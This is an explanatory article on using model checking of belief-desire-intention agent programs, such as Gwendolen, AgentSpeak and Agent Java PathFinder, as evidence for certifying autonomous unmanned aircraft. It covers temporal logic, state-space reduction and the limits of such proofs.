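# Model checking belief-desire-intention agent programs as evidence for certifying autonomous aircraft

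## Agents, model checking and aircraft certification: the background

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that chooses its actions using explicit records of its beliefs about its surroundings, its goals and the courses of action it has already adopted. Model checking is an automatic method that explores every possible execution of a system and tests each one against a requirement written in formal logic. Since about 2011, researchers, mainly at the University of Liverpool, have combined the two, hoping to get autonomous unmanned aircraft certified. Certification is a regulator's formal finding that a system meets the requirements for its intended use. The researchers proposed that if a BDI agent makes the decisions a pilot would otherwise make, a model checker can show whether those decisions always comply with the rules for pilots, and the manufacturer can give the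 regulator the result as evidence.

### Beliefs, goals, intentions and plans

An early argument for building a program this way comes from aviation. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) worked out what a system that sequences arriving aircraft at an airport has to store. No single sensor reading covers the whole situation. Wind data, for instance, arrive from some aircraft at some places and times, so the system must keep an updated record of the situation, called its beliefs. It may also have several conflicting objectives at once, called its desires, such as landing one flight at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while keeping the runway as busy as possible.

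The need for intentions is less obvious. Once the system has picked a course of action, it could recalculate the best choice after every change in the wind or carry out the first choice regardless. Constant recalculation takes time, during which the situation changes again, while never reconsidering may mean finishing something that no longer makes sense. Rao and Georgeff therefore stored the chosen course separately, as an intention, to be reconsidered only when something significant changes. This works only if the system can spot a significant change at once, which they assumed. The designer then chooses how easily an agent gives up an intention. Rao and Georgeff described a "blindly committed" agent that rejects any new belief or desire that conflicts with its commitments, a "single-minded" one that drops commitments when its beliefs change, and an "open-minded" one that also drops them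 when its desires change.

A belief here is stored information that may be false. Rao and Georgeff distinguished it from knowledge because a sensor can be less accurate than the designer supposed. The mental terms are metaphors. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014), Webster, Cameron and colleagues explicitly denied that their aircraft agent had beliefs or desires in the human sense. They used the terms because people find it natural to describe decisions that way. They also called desires "goals", as programmers in this field generally do.

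What connects beliefs and goals to action is the plan, a rule that the programmer writes in advance. In Gwendolen, the BDI language of the Liverpool aircraft work, a plan has this form:

`event : guard <- deeds`

The event triggers the plan and is often the arrival of a new belief or goal. The guard is a condition on the agent's current beliefs and goals. The deeds are the steps the agent carries out if the guard holds.

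Take an aircraft in cruise with another aircraft coming towards it head-on. The Rules of the Air, the legal rules of conduct for pilots, require each aircraft to alter course to the right. An earlier Liverpool paper from 2011, by Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, contains several plans for this encounter. Boiled down to one, they come to something like this:

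`+objectApproaching : {B normalFlight, B direction(D)} <- -direction(D), +direction(right), turnRight`

A plus sign adds an item, a minus sign deletes one, and B marks something the agent believes. The variable D matches whatever direction the agent has recorded.

1. The detection sensor reports an object ahead. This piece of incoming information is a percept.
2. The agent adds `objectApproaching` to its belief base, the store of everything it currently believes.
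3. The new belief is an event, so the agent looks for plans that begin with it and finds this one.
4. It tests the guard. The belief base contains `normalFlight` and a direction, so the guard holds. Had the aircraft still been parked, `normalFlight` would have been missing and the plan would not have run.
5. The agent adopts the deeds as an intention, which it holds as a stack of steps still to do.
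6. It works through the stack: it deletes the old direction, records the new one and issues the command to turn.

An investigator who later asks why the aircraft turned can find in the trace the event, the beliefs that satisfied the guard and the plan that supplied the command. Webster and colleagues considered this crucial for certification. The trace explains a decision but does not justify it, since it would be just as clear if the programmer had mistakenly written `left` for `right`.

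### The agent decides, the flight control system flies

In the generic architecture that Webster and colleagues set out in 2014, the aircraft has an agent and a conventional flight control system, which both receive information from the environment and communicate with each other. The agent makes abstract decisions, such as when to taxi, what to tell air traffic control and where to fly. The flight control system, which is similar to an ordinary autopilot, converts commands such as `turnRight` into exact inputs for the engine and control surfaces. For example, the action `turnToHeading(0)` goes to the heading controller, which alters course until the aircraft points north.

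An agent may keep less detail than its sensors provide. A sensor might measure an aircraft 541.2 feet away, on a heading of 220.8 degrees, at 161.3 knots. The agent could store those numbers as they are, round them to 540, 220 and 160, or keep only the fact that separation from the other aircraft is safe. The coarsest version is the most convenient for model checking, because a yes-or-no fact gives the checker two cases to consider, whereas a distance in feet gives thousands.

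If the agent stores only "separation is safe", no analysis of the agent can reveal whether the sensor applied the right threshold. A similar limit applies to the agent's outputs. In the head-on plan, the agent itself writes `direction(right)` into its belief base, so a proof that it always comes to hold that belief shows only what the agent decides. Whether the aircraft then turns depends on the flight control system, and engineers have long-established methods for testing and certifying such systems.

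### Model checking on three states

Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis independently in France, founded model checking with papers published in 1981. In their later Turing Award lecture, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), in *Model Checking*, described it as an algorithmic way to determine whether an abstract model of a design satisfies a formula of temporal logic. A toy example shows what this involves. An aircraft waits at its parking position, the ramp, and may not taxi until air traffic control clears it to do so. The whole system has three states:

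| State | Flight phase | Taxi clearance | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | at the ramp | no | R or C |
| C | at the ramp | yes | T |
| T | taxying | yes | T |

From R the system can stay at R if the controller has not yet answered, or move to C if it has. An execution is an endless path through the table, such as R, R, C, T, T, T and so on. There are infinitely many such paths, because the wait at R can last any number of steps, but a checker has only three states to visit.

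Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for requirements on executions. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, and three of them do most of the work in the aircraft studies:

- □p, "always p": p holds now and in every later state.
- ◇p, "eventually p": p holds now or in some later state.
- p U q, "p until q": q holds sooner or later, and p holds in every state before that.

The rule about clearance becomes □(taxying → cleared), where the arrow means "if ... then". The checker starts at R and tests the condition in each state it can reach. The aircraft is taxying only in state T, and it has clearance there, so the requirement holds on every execution.

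Now suppose the programmer forgot to put clearance in the guard of the taxi plan. The system then has a fourth state, X, in which the aircraft taxies without clearance, and X can directly follow R. The checker reaches X, finds that the condition fails there, and reports the path R, X. This path is a counterexample, a concrete execution that breaks the requirement, and the developer can use it to find the fault. Much of the practical value of model checking comes from finding such counterexamples. A test pilot or a simulation would find the same fault only if somebody happened to try the case in which the controller stays silent.

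A proof shows that a program follows a rule only if the formula being checked expresses that rule correctly. Webster and colleagues warned in their 2011 paper that □(x → y) and x → □y mean different things, and the faulty system shows why the difference matters. The formula taxying → □cleared requires clearance only if the aircraft is taxying in the very first state. The aircraft starts at the ramp, so the formula is true, and the checker would pass a program that taxies without permission.

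□(taxying → cleared) is a safety property: something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good does happen, such as ◇taxying, "the aircraft eventually taxies". The two kinds fail in different ways. A finite stretch of execution is enough to break a safety property, as R, X did. No finite stretch can break ◇taxying, because the aircraft might always taxi later, so the counterexample has to be an endless one. Even the correct three-state system has such an execution, the path R, R, R, ... on which the controller never answers. (Webster and colleagues used narrower terms in 2014. They called ◇good a "reachability" property and kept "liveness" for □◇good, "good things keep happening". Common usage puts both under liveness.)

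On that path, the agent is correctly waiting for permission. A developer would therefore weaken the requirement to ◇cleared → ◇taxying: if clearance ever comes, the aircraft eventually taxies. This holds in the three-state system, but it now depends on a condition about the controller that no study of the agent can establish. The formula (¬taxying) U cleared, "no taxying until cleared", also depends on the controller. It fails on the endless wait because "until" requires clearance to arrive as well as forbidding taxying before then. Dropping liveness altogether would not solve the problem, since an aircraft that never leaves the ramp obeys every rule about clearance.

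### From hand-written models to running programs

The table of three states is a model written by hand. Writing such a model for a real system takes a lot of work, and the checker examines the model rather than the program the aircraft runs. Webster and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that if a manufacturer already has flight software in a conventional language, a separate model of it may be inaccurate, in which case a successful check gives the regulator no useful evidence.

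Program model checking narrows the gap by running the program's own code. In outline, the checker executes the program inside a controlled environment and tests the property at each state. When more than one thing could happen next, it tries one, then goes back and tries the others. It stops with an error if the property fails and reports success once it has tried every possibility. Java PathFinder, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center, does this for Java programs, and the Liverpool group's checker for BDI agents builds on it.

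Program checkers are slow because they run real code. According to Webster and colleagues in 2014, they can need minutes, hours or even days, while conventional model checkers take on the order of seconds. Both kinds take longer as branching points are added, because the number of possible executions grows exponentially. Ten independent yes-or-no percepts give 1,024 combinations at a single moment. Model checking also needs a finite number of states to explore. Clarke, in a lecture abstract titled *Model Checking*, defined its scope as systems that are finite-state or have finite-state abstractions. Separating the agent from the flight control system helps meet this requirement, because the agent moves among a limited number of discrete situations while the physics of flight is continuous.

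A program that always behaves the same way has no branches. In the aircraft work, the branches come partly from Java's handling of parallel threads but largely from events outside the agent, such as whether the controller answers or the sensor reports an intruder. Someone still has to write an environment model that specifies what inputs can reach the agent and when. This model stands in for sensors, other aircraft and the physical world, and it is written by hand even when the agent's actual code is checked. Program model checking therefore removes doubt about whether the agent is modelled accurately, but the environment model may still not match the world.

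### What certification leaves to the pilot

In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), Fisher, Collins and colleagues distinguished between regulation, certification and standards, terms that people often use loosely. Regulations are the rules, policies and laws that an authority sets for the safe design and operation of systems. Certification is an independent body's determination that a system complies with them. Standards are documents, usually written by panels of experts, that give guidance on how to prove compliance. Fisher and colleagues stressed that certification is a legal judgement, not a scientific guarantee of safety. The law treats a certified system as safe enough, with a risk acceptable to the regulator.

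To certify a new type of conventional aircraft, the manufacturer shows an authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States or the Civil Aviation Authority in Britain, that the aircraft meets the regulations, and the authority issues a type certificate. The manufacturer does not have to prove anything about the pilot, who is assessed separately through licensing. As Webster and colleagues observed in 2011, everyone assumes that a suitably qualified crew will operate the aircraft, and pilots must learn to make sound decisions, among other skills, to earn a licence.

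Neither aircraft certification nor pilot licensing adequately covers an aircraft that makes its own decisions. Patchett, Jump and Fisher (2015), in *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems*, traced the problem to the way engineers analyse failures. For each function of the aircraft, engineers ask whether the system might perform it when it is not wanted, fail to perform it when it is, or perform it incorrectly. This works well for analysing how a control surface responds to a command. It does little to establish whether the command was wise, because in a manned aircraft that judgement was left to the pilot and was not certified. Licensing does not cover the aircraft's decisions either, because a licence is issued to a person.

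Patchett and colleagues distinguished between an aircraft being "safe to fly" and being "flown safely". An aircraft is safe to fly if its design and equipment meet the certification requirements, including the requirement that failures with worse consequences be rarer. It is flown safely if whoever is in charge operates it according to flight procedures and the Rules of the Air. They had little doubt that industry could eventually build an unmanned aircraft that was safe to fly. Flying it safely was harder, because the operating rules had developed over a century on the assumption that a person was on board. For example, the duty to "see and avoid" other aircraft assumes that someone can look out of the window.

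A remote pilot on the ground might close this gap, but only while the radio link works. Guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization at the time required a remote pilot for any unmanned aircraft flying near other civil aircraft, and the organisation did not foresee fully autonomous operation. Webster and colleagues accepted this in 2014 and assumed that a remote pilot could always override their agent. They pointed out, however, that radio links fail. When the link drops, a remotely piloted aircraft becomes autonomous even if nobody planned for it, and software makes the decisions for those seconds or minutes. This argument seems right, but it supports certifying an agent for emergencies and interruptions more directly than for whole flights.

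Progress had also stalled because designers wanted clear rules before they would pay to develop an autonomous aircraft, while regulators wanted to examine an actual system before they would write the rules. Patchett and colleagues called this an impasse, and Webster and colleagues had described the same problem a year earlier. The two papers share two authors, Michael Fisher and Mike Jump, and both propose formal verification as part of the remedy, so this is the researchers' account of the regulators' reluctance, not the regulators' own.

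Patchett and colleagues proposed treating the agent as the component that must behave like a licensed pilot, and using the Rules of the Air as a first written description of how such a pilot behaves. They argued that testing alone was not enough, because tests cover only a sample of the possible behaviours and guarantee nothing about the rest. They also saw an advantage in checking the actual decision-making software, because the agent that passes the check is the same one that will fly. Certification flights for manned aircraft instead use expert test pilots, whose judgement may differ from that of the airline pilot at the controls on a given day.

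Exhaustive checking does not solve every problem that autonomy poses for certification. Fisher and colleagues complained that existing approaches often assume a finite set of hazards that engineers can identify beforehand and that will not change over the system's life. A model checker depends on a similar assumption, since it explores every combination of percepts on a list written by a person. If a situation produces a percept that is not on the list, the proof does not cover it. In 2011, Webster and colleagues called compliance with the Rules of the Air one piece of evidence in support of a certification application, and did not claim that it would be enough. They noted that flying safely sometimes means breaking a rule, and that pilots must also show airmanship, the sound judgement expected of a competent pilot beyond what the rules spell out.

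## Translating AgentSpeak programs for existing model checkers

Before the aircraft studies, between 2003 and 2006, Rafael Bordini, Michael Fisher and Michael Wooldridge, then all at Liverpool, and Willem Visser of NASA's Ames Research Center developed a way to model check programs in AgentSpeak, a BDI language that Rao introduced in 1996. They translated each program into a language that an existing checker could read, because existing checkers had years of development behind them. *Model Checking Multi-Agent Programs with CASP* (Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, 2003) describes the resulting toolkit, which translates AgentSpeak into either Promela, the input language of a widely used LTL checker called Spin, or Java, for Java PathFinder.

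### A finite version of AgentSpeak

Model checking requires a finite number of states, but an ordinary AgentSpeak program's belief base, event queue and intention stacks can keep growing for as long as it runs. Promela requires a declared size for each of these structures. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2003) therefore defined AgentSpeak(F), a finite-state version of the language in which the user must supply nine limits to translate a program into Promela.

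Bordini, Fisher and colleagues list nine limits for AgentSpeak programs in *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*. Three apply to the program text and cap the number of terms in a predicate, conditions in a guard, and variables in a plan. The other six apply to the running agent and cap the number of beliefs it holds at once, beliefs that share a predicate, events waiting to be handled, plan instances among its intentions, actions waiting for the environment to carry them out, and stored messages from other agents.

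Some of these limits are guesses. The right limit on waiting events, for instance, depends on how quickly the environment is likely to change. If the agent ever needs more plan instances than the limit allows, an assertion in the Promela code fails and the verification stops. The other limits work in a similar way, so a guess that is too low does not lead to a false proof. A completed check therefore also shows that the agent stays within its limits, at least in the modelled environment.

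AgentSpeak(F) bans nested terms. Without this ban, even a limited number of beliefs could take infinitely many values, because a single slot could hold `near(rock)`, `near(near(rock))` and so on. Another restriction, on variables in triggering events, prevents a plan from returning a result directly to the plan that called it, so the programmer has to store the result as a belief and look it up afterwards.

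Java needs fewer of these limits, because Java PathFinder accepts data structures with no fixed size. The user still has to keep them small enough for the search to finish.

### One plan in Promela

The group's cleaning-robot example shows what the translator does. Robot r1 searches a grid for garbage, one square at a time, and carries whatever it finds to robot r2, which stands at an incinerator and burns it. One of r1's plans is:

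`+garbage(r1) : checking(slots) <- !stop(check); !take(garb,r2); !continue(check).`

The exclamation mark introduces a goal to achieve. If r1 notices garbage on its square while it is checking squares, it should stop checking, take the garbage to r2 and then carry on. In Promela, channels normally carry messages between processes, but the translator uses them as lists. It also replaces every name with an integer, because Promela has no text strings. The plan then runs like this:

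1. The environment, a process that the user writes by hand, puts `garbage(r1)` in the channel of percepts.
2. The agent compares the percepts with its belief base, which is another channel. It adds the missing belief and puts the event `+garbage(r1)` in a queue.
3. The agent takes the first event from the queue and tries its plans in the order in which the programmer wrote them. This plan's trigger matches and `checking(slots)` is in the belief base, so the plan applies. If no plan had applied, the agent would have discarded the event.
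4. The agent records the plan instance in an array, along with the values of its variables and a counter that points to the first deed. It then puts the instance's position in the array, say 0, in a queue of intentions that are ready to run.
5. The agent takes 0 from that queue and runs one deed. Here the deed is the goal `!stop(check)`, so the agent adds the event `+!stop(check)` to the event queue, labelled with 0. It leaves 0 out of the ready queue, which suspends the intention.
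6. In a later cycle the agent finds a plan for stopping. When that plan finishes, 0 goes back into the ready queue and the robot can move on to `!take(garb,r2)`.

An earlier version of this plan had an empty guard. While r1 was carrying one piece of garbage to r2, it reacted to any other piece it passed, and its behaviour became inconsistent. The fault appears only when a second piece lies on the route, and the checker found it because it tries every arrangement.

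Each agent repeatedly reads its messages, revises its beliefs, chooses a plan for an event and executes one deed. Spin treats each of these four stages as indivisible but explores every order in which different agents' stages can occur, so the check covers robots that run at different speeds.

### Beliefs and intentions as entries in a list

LTL has no operators for belief or intention. Rao and Georgeff's BDI logics add them using possible worlds. An agent believes something if it is true in every world the agent considers possible, and desires and intentions each have their own sets of worlds. A running program contains no such worlds, and Bordini and colleagues pointed out that Rao and Georgeff had developed algorithms for checking these logics but had proposed no way to get the required model from a program.

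They defined the three attitudes by what the AgentSpeak interpreter stores:

- The agent believes a fact if the fact is in its belief base.
- The agent intends a goal if that goal triggered a plan that is now part of one of its intentions, including suspended ones.
- The agent desires a goal if it intends the goal, or if the event of adopting the goal is waiting in the queue.

In the cleaning example, the robot r1 desires `stop(check)` at step 5, when the goal enters the queue, and intends it at step 6, once it has chosen a plan. At step 4, r1 has just committed itself to dealing with the garbage, but oddly it does not intend anything under the definition, because a belief triggered the plan and only goals count.

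The checker can test whether an agent has a belief, desire or intention by looking in a list, so a requirement about these attitudes becomes an ordinary LTL formula that Spin can process. The property language has the operators Bel, Des and Int for the three attitudes, and Does for an action that the environment is about to carry out. A fact without an operator refers to the environment itself, so `Bel r1 garbage(r1)` can be true while `garbage(r1)` is false.

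This reading also avoids crediting the program with reasoning it never does. In a possible-worlds logic, an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. If an aircraft agent in such a logic believes that it has fuel for 20 minutes and that the nearest aerodrome is 30 minutes away, it also believes that its fuel will run out before it gets there. An AgentSpeak agent holds that belief only if a plan or a percept adds it. *Using Theorem Proving to Verify Properties of Agent Programs* likewise takes the view that if a program merely matches facts against a database, its beliefs should not be modelled as closed under logical consequence.

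The language for stating properties is much weaker than Rao and Georgeff's logics, because belief, desire and intention apply only to single facts or goals. Unlike in those logics, a developer cannot directly express that an agent believes one of two runways is clear without knowing which, or that it believes another agent believes something.

Under this definition of belief, an agent also counts as believing that a statement is false if it has no entry for it. An aircraft agent with no entry for nearby traffic therefore counts as believing that there is none, whether its sensor has found the sky clear or has stopped working. The programmer can add a separate belief about the sensor's state, but the logic does not require it.

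### An auction and two cleaning robots

One of the group's early tests was a simplified auction. The environment announces ten auctions, and the highest bid wins each one. Agent ag1 always bids 6, ag2 bids 4 and ag3 bids 3. If ag3 has won nothing after a set number of auctions, it proposes an alliance to ag2. When ag2 agrees, it drops its bid to 0 and ag3 bids 7 for both.

Bordini and colleagues used both checkers to verify several properties, including that if ag3 has not won and desires an alliance, it eventually intends one, that ag2 and ag3 eventually both believe they are allied, and that ag3 wins once they do. The winning bid follows from the bid values, since 7 is higher than 6, but the check also covers the exchange of messages that leads to it. They gave no running times for the auction in the toolkit paper, and noted only that Java PathFinder did not scale as well as Spin.

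They did publish times for the cleaning robots. The grid had 25 squares with two pieces of garbage placed at random, and r1's arm could fail to pick up a piece at most twice. Bordini and colleagues wrote six requirements, and both checkers verified five of them. The sixth looked just as reasonable:

□(Bel r1 garbage(r1) → ◇garbage(r2))

The requirement is that whenever r1 believes there is garbage on its own square, there will be garbage on r2's square now or later. This fails at the end of the job, when r1 drops the last piece at the incinerator and r2 burns it before r1 has revised its beliefs. Robot r1 still believes there is garbage where it is standing, but there is none left to appear on r2's square. The robots behaved correctly, but the person who wrote the requirement forgot that a belief can be out of date.

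For the requirement that r1 at some point both intends to continue checking and believes that it is checking, Spin explored 333,413 states and Java PathFinder 236,946. They took very different amounts of time:

| Position of the garbage | Spin | Java PathFinder |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.78 seconds | 18 hours 49 minutes |
| Fixed | 5.25 seconds | 76.63 seconds |

There are 300 ways to place two pieces on different squares of a 25-square grid. Allowing for random placement multiplied Spin's time by more than 12 and Java PathFinder's by nearly 900. With random placement, Java PathFinder took about a thousand times as long as Spin, although it explored fewer states. Bordini and colleagues attribute this difference to the usual overhead of running real code.

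These figures come from an old version of Java PathFinder. The group was also building parts of the AgentSpeak interpreter into the checker, and early experiments suggested that this would make it at least ten times faster. With a tenfold speedup, checking two robots on a small grid would still take nearly two hours.

### Removing plans that cannot matter

A model checker has less to explore if the program contains only the plans that bear on the requirement. The group tried removing the other plans from a 25-plan program for an imaginary Mars rover. The scenario was loosely based on one day of NASA's Sojourner mission, when the rover failed to position itself correctly beside a rock, so its spectrometer arm collected no useful data. The imaginary rover should examine any rock with green patches unless its battery is low, and send its data to Earth before its energy runs out.

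Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2004), in *Model Checking Rational Agents*, gave two requirements for it. The first is that whenever the rover places the arm on a rock, it believes it is correctly positioned:

□(Does amr place_spectrometer(R) → Bel amr correctly_positioned(R))

Here `amr` is the rover and R is a rock. A rover that satisfies this formula could still repeat Sojourner's mistake if its belief about its position were false. The other requirement is that once the rover intends to transmit its remaining data, it eventually has no unsent data. According to Bordini and colleagues, this ensures that the batteries last until transmission ends, but that holds only to the extent that the hand-written environment models the batteries correctly.

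Before translating the rover program, they cut it down with a method called property-based slicing. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, in *State-Space Reduction Techniques in Agent Verification*, described three stages:

1. Draw a graph of everything in the program that can influence something else. For example, an arrow runs from a goal in one plan to each plan that the goal can trigger, and from an action to the percepts it can change. For this purpose the user describes the environment as a list of rules that connect actions to percepts.
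2. Take each belief, desire, intention or action in the requirement and find the places in the program that can make it true or false. Mark every plan from which a path in the graph leads to one of those places.
3. Delete the unmarked plans.

The definitions of desire and intention affect which plans the slice keeps. If the requirement is only that an agent desires goal g, the slice may leave out the plan for achieving g, because the agent desires g as soon as some other plan adopts it as a goal. If the requirement is that the agent intends g, the slice must keep the plan, because an agent cannot intend g without a plan for achieving it.

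For the requirement about the arm, the slice left out the four plans for sending data to Earth, because they can run only after the rover has placed the arm. This cut checking time by 25.6% and memory by 33%. For the requirement about transmission, slicing removed only one plan, the one that made the rover react to ordinary rocks along the way. Even so, time fell by about 26% and memory by 21%, because the checker no longer had to explore all the ways the rover could approach a new rock during a transmission.

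Spin's own slicing method did not reduce the state space. It works on the Promela code, where every plan goes through the same queues and the same interpreter, so it probably could not identify the irrelevant plans. Slicing has to happen before the AgentSpeak program is translated into Promela.

A slice is useful only if checking the requirement on the smaller program gives the same result as checking it on the original. The 2004 paper on slicing outlined a proof of this but left out messages between agents, on the grounds that the environment can model their effects. *Property-based slicing for agent verification* (Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, 2009) went further and showed that the two programs' state spaces are "stuttering-equivalent", meaning that their executions match once repeated states that do not differ in anything relevant to the requirement are merged. The property language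 leaves out LTL's "next" operator, which could detect such repeats.

In *Slicing Agent Programs for more Efficient Verification*, Winikoff, Dennis and Fisher cited the 2009 article's 61% cut in running time for one property. They also found that the method can keep plans that will never run, because it ignores the order of the steps in a plan and the agent's initial goals. A more serious problem for using the result as evidence is that the example program contained a built-in action for dropping desires, and they could not tell how the algorithm handled it. If a slicer overlooks such an effect, it might delete a plan that matters, and the checker's result would be correct for the sliced program but might not hold for the original.

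The savings are real, but a single extra yes-or-no percept can more than cancel a saving of a quarter.

### Trusting the translator

In 2004, Bordini and colleagues presented their approach as a way to verify an agent system "without the usual gap between design and implementation". The approach removes the need to write a model of the agent by hand, but Spin runs Promela versions of the program and the AgentSpeak interpreter, not the AgentSpeak program itself. A robot in the field would use a different interpreter, so the proof applies to the robot only if the two interpreters behave alike.

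The Promela version and the program the robot runs could differ in small but important ways. By default, the Promela version handles events in the order they arrive, whereas AgentSpeak lets a programmer choose a different order. If the robot's interpreter takes urgent events first and nobody has made the same change in the Promela code, the checker examines decisions the robot would not make and may miss some that it would. The translation of the requirement needs to be checked as carefully, because a mistake in the code that looks up intentions would change the meaning of every formula that mentions them.

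A translator is still easier to trust than a series of hand-written models, because engineers can examine it once and use it for many programs. That advantage shrinks if every BDI language needs its own translator. Languages differ in how they choose plans and how they handle plan failure, which AgentSpeak(F) did not yet support. Each new translator would need its own definitions of belief and intention, slicing method and argument for its correctness.

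The group's next tool, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), avoided this by giving several BDI languages a common foundation in Java. In *Automated verification of multi-agent programs*, Muller, Fisher and colleagues described it as an extension of Java PathFinder with a unifying framework for agent programming languages. Using Java meant giving up Spin's speed. In *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018) went back to translation, partly because they considered both Java PathFinder and AJPF a computational bottleneck.

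## Gwendolen and Agent Java PathFinder: checking the program itself

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) runs a BDI program in a Java interpreter instead of translating it into another checker's language. Java PathFinder explores everything the interpreter can do. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) is the first complete description of the tool.

### Four layers of software

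Java PathFinder is the bottom layer. A compiler turns a Java program into simple instructions called bytecode, and a program called a virtual machine carries them out. Java PathFinder is a virtual machine that runs on top of an ordinary one. It saves the program's state at each branching point so that it can return there. It also compares each state it reaches with those it has already visited, and abandons the path if it finds a match.

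The Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), built on top of this, is a set of Java classes for the parts that BDI languages share, such as belief bases, plan libraries and intentions. It includes ready-made rules for common steps such as adding a belief. To build an interpreter, a developer arranges these rules in the order the language prescribes and writes any that are missing. Dennis and colleagues took about a week to do this for the language SAAPL and about two weeks for GOAL. They then checked a system in which SAAPL, GOAL and Gwendolen agents worked together, which a translator for a single language could not have handled.

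The interpreter for a particular language sits above the AIL. Gwendolen's interpreter came first, because the language grew out of the early design work on the AIL. The top layer is the agent program, a text file of beliefs, goals and plans.

AJPF adds a language for stating requirements about agents and the means to check them. The group had to write its own LTL checker because Java PathFinder no longer supported LTL and mainly checked for faults such as deadlocks and uncaught exceptions.

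The whole package is called MCAPL, for "model-checking agent programming languages". *The MCAPL Framework including the Agent Infrastructure Layer and Agent Java Pathfinder* (Dennis, 2018) lists its main languages as Gwendolen, GOAL and EASS, a variant of Gwendolen for programs that control physical systems. The University of Manchester published a new release, *The MCAPL Framework*, in 2024. The code repository, *mcapl/mcapl*, also contains a variant of Gwendolen for ethical reasoning and a verifier for BDI programs in Python.

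### Gwendolen's reasoning cycle

A toy aircraft agent with three plans is enough to show how Gwendolen works. It comes from Dennis, Fisher and Webster, in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, who based it on the larger agent in the Liverpool aircraft studies:

```
:Initial Goals:
fly [perform]
:Plans:
+!fly [perform] : {True} <- +airborne;
+airborne : {True} <- normal, +normalFlight, +direction(straight);
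+collision : {B airborne} <- evade;
```

The agent starts with the goal `fly`. `True` is a guard that always holds, and `normal` and `evade` are actions that the agent passes to the rest of the aircraft.

Gwendolen has two kinds of goal. A perform goal, such as `fly`, is a task for which the agent carries out a plan once, whatever the result. An achieve goal describes a state, such as being at the runway. The agent skips the plan if it already believes it has reached that state, and plans again if the first plan ends without producing that belief.

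An intention is a stack of rows, each holding a deed, the event that led to it and the values of any variables. If the agent has not yet chosen a plan for an event, the row holds a "no plan yet" marker instead of a deed. Dennis (2017), in *Gwendolen Semantics*, defined the reasoning cycle as six stages, which the interpreter repeats:

- Stage A: The agent chooses an intention to work on, by default the newest one that is not suspended. A plan can also lock an intention so that the agent sticks with it. If every intention is suspended, the agent skips to stage E.
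- Stage B: If the top row already has a deed, the agent will simply continue. If the row says "no plan yet", the agent collects every plan whose event matches and whose guard holds.
- Stage C: The agent picks one of these plans, by default the first in the program, and replaces the top row with the plan's deeds.
- Stage D: The agent carries out the top deed. It may add or delete a belief, adopt or drop a goal, perform an action, send a message, or wait for a belief.
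- Stage E: The agent asks the environment for percepts and messages. For each new percept it creates an intention to add a belief, and for each percept that has disappeared, an intention to delete one.
- Stage F: The agent turns each message into an event, to which a plan may respond.

The agent handles only one deed per cycle, so it takes time to react. When a collision warning arrives in stage E, the agent only creates an intention to add the belief. It adds `collision` to its belief base in stage D of the next cycle at the earliest, which creates a new event. In the cycle after that, it can find the plan for this event and carry out `evade`. Other intentions may delay it further. The agent's beliefs therefore lag behind its percepts even if the sensor works perfectly. EASS shortens the delay by updating the belief base directly in stage E.

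A Gwendolen agent discards a new-belief event if no plan applies to it, because most new beliefs need no response. If no plan applies to a goal, the agent creates a "problem goal" event, which the programmer can write a plan to handle.

AJPF tests a requirement only at the points where the interpreter's designer has decided the agent's state is ready for inspection, not after every rule the interpreter applies. In 2011, Dennis and colleagues generally chose the end of a whole cycle, because each test can add branches to the search.

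The two-stage paper by Dennis and colleagues describes two steps in the inspection. First, AJPF works out which of the facts in the requirement are true, for example at the end of each cycle, and stores the results. Then the part of the tool that checks the requirement reads those results, but only when Java PathFinder registers a transition, typically at a choice between agents or a random choice. On this description, the check could miss a belief that the agent gains and loses between two transitions.

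### What the operators inspect

AJPF's property language adds five operators to LTL. In the table, `ag` names an agent and f is a single fact without variables. The examples use the toy aircraft, named `ua`.

| Operator | True when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| B(ag, f) | f follows from the agent's belief base | ◇B(ua, airborne) |
| G(ag, f) | f is among the agent's goals | ◇G(ua, fly) |
| I(ag, f) | f is among its goals and the agent has selected a plan for it | □(G(ua, fly) → ◇I(ua, fly)) |
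| A(ag, f) | the last action that changed the environment was f, and this agent performed it | □(B(ua, collision) → ◇A(ua, evade)) |
| P(f) | f is a percept that holds in the environment | □(P(collision) → ◇B(ua, collision)) |

In the AgentSpeak tools, B checked only whether a belief was in a list. Here it also covers whatever the agent can derive from its stored beliefs using rules that the programmer writes in the style of the logic programming language Prolog. If a rule compares remaining fuel with flying time, for instance, an agent that has stored both figures can derive the belief that it will run out of fuel. The agent still draws no conclusions for which it has no rule.

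AJPF evaluates the goal operator G by searching the agent's intentions for events in which the agent committed itself to a goal, because an AIL agent does not keep a separate list of goals. For the intention operator I, AJPF applies the same test and also requires that the agent has selected a plan.

The example property for I requires that whenever the agent has the goal `fly`, it eventually intends to fly. Under the 2017 rules, the toy agent would fail this property even though it does what the programmer wanted. The plan for `fly` has a single deed, so the agent selects the plan in stage B and finishes it in stage D of the same cycle. If AJPF inspects the agent only at the end of each cycle, it first finds a goal without a plan and then no goal at all, so it misses the intention.

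The definition of A also has a pitfall, which could let a faulty program pass. After the toy aircraft has evaded once, A(ua, evade) stays true until the agent performs a different action. The only other action is `normal`, which the agent performs only once, when it becomes airborne. If a second collision warning came later, the old manoeuvre would satisfy the formula in the table even if the agent ignored the new warning. To prevent this, the programmer could make the agent perform `normal` after each manoeuvre, so that A(ua, evade) becomes false again.

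P is the only operator that refers to anything outside the agent. Together, P and B let a developer distinguish a collision that is about to happen from one that the agent has noticed. But P refers to the modelled environment, so P(collision) means that a collision is ahead in the Java class that represents the world.

### One check from start to finish

Take the requirement that whenever the toy agent believes a collision is coming, it eventually evades:

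□(B(ua, collision) → ◇A(ua, evade))

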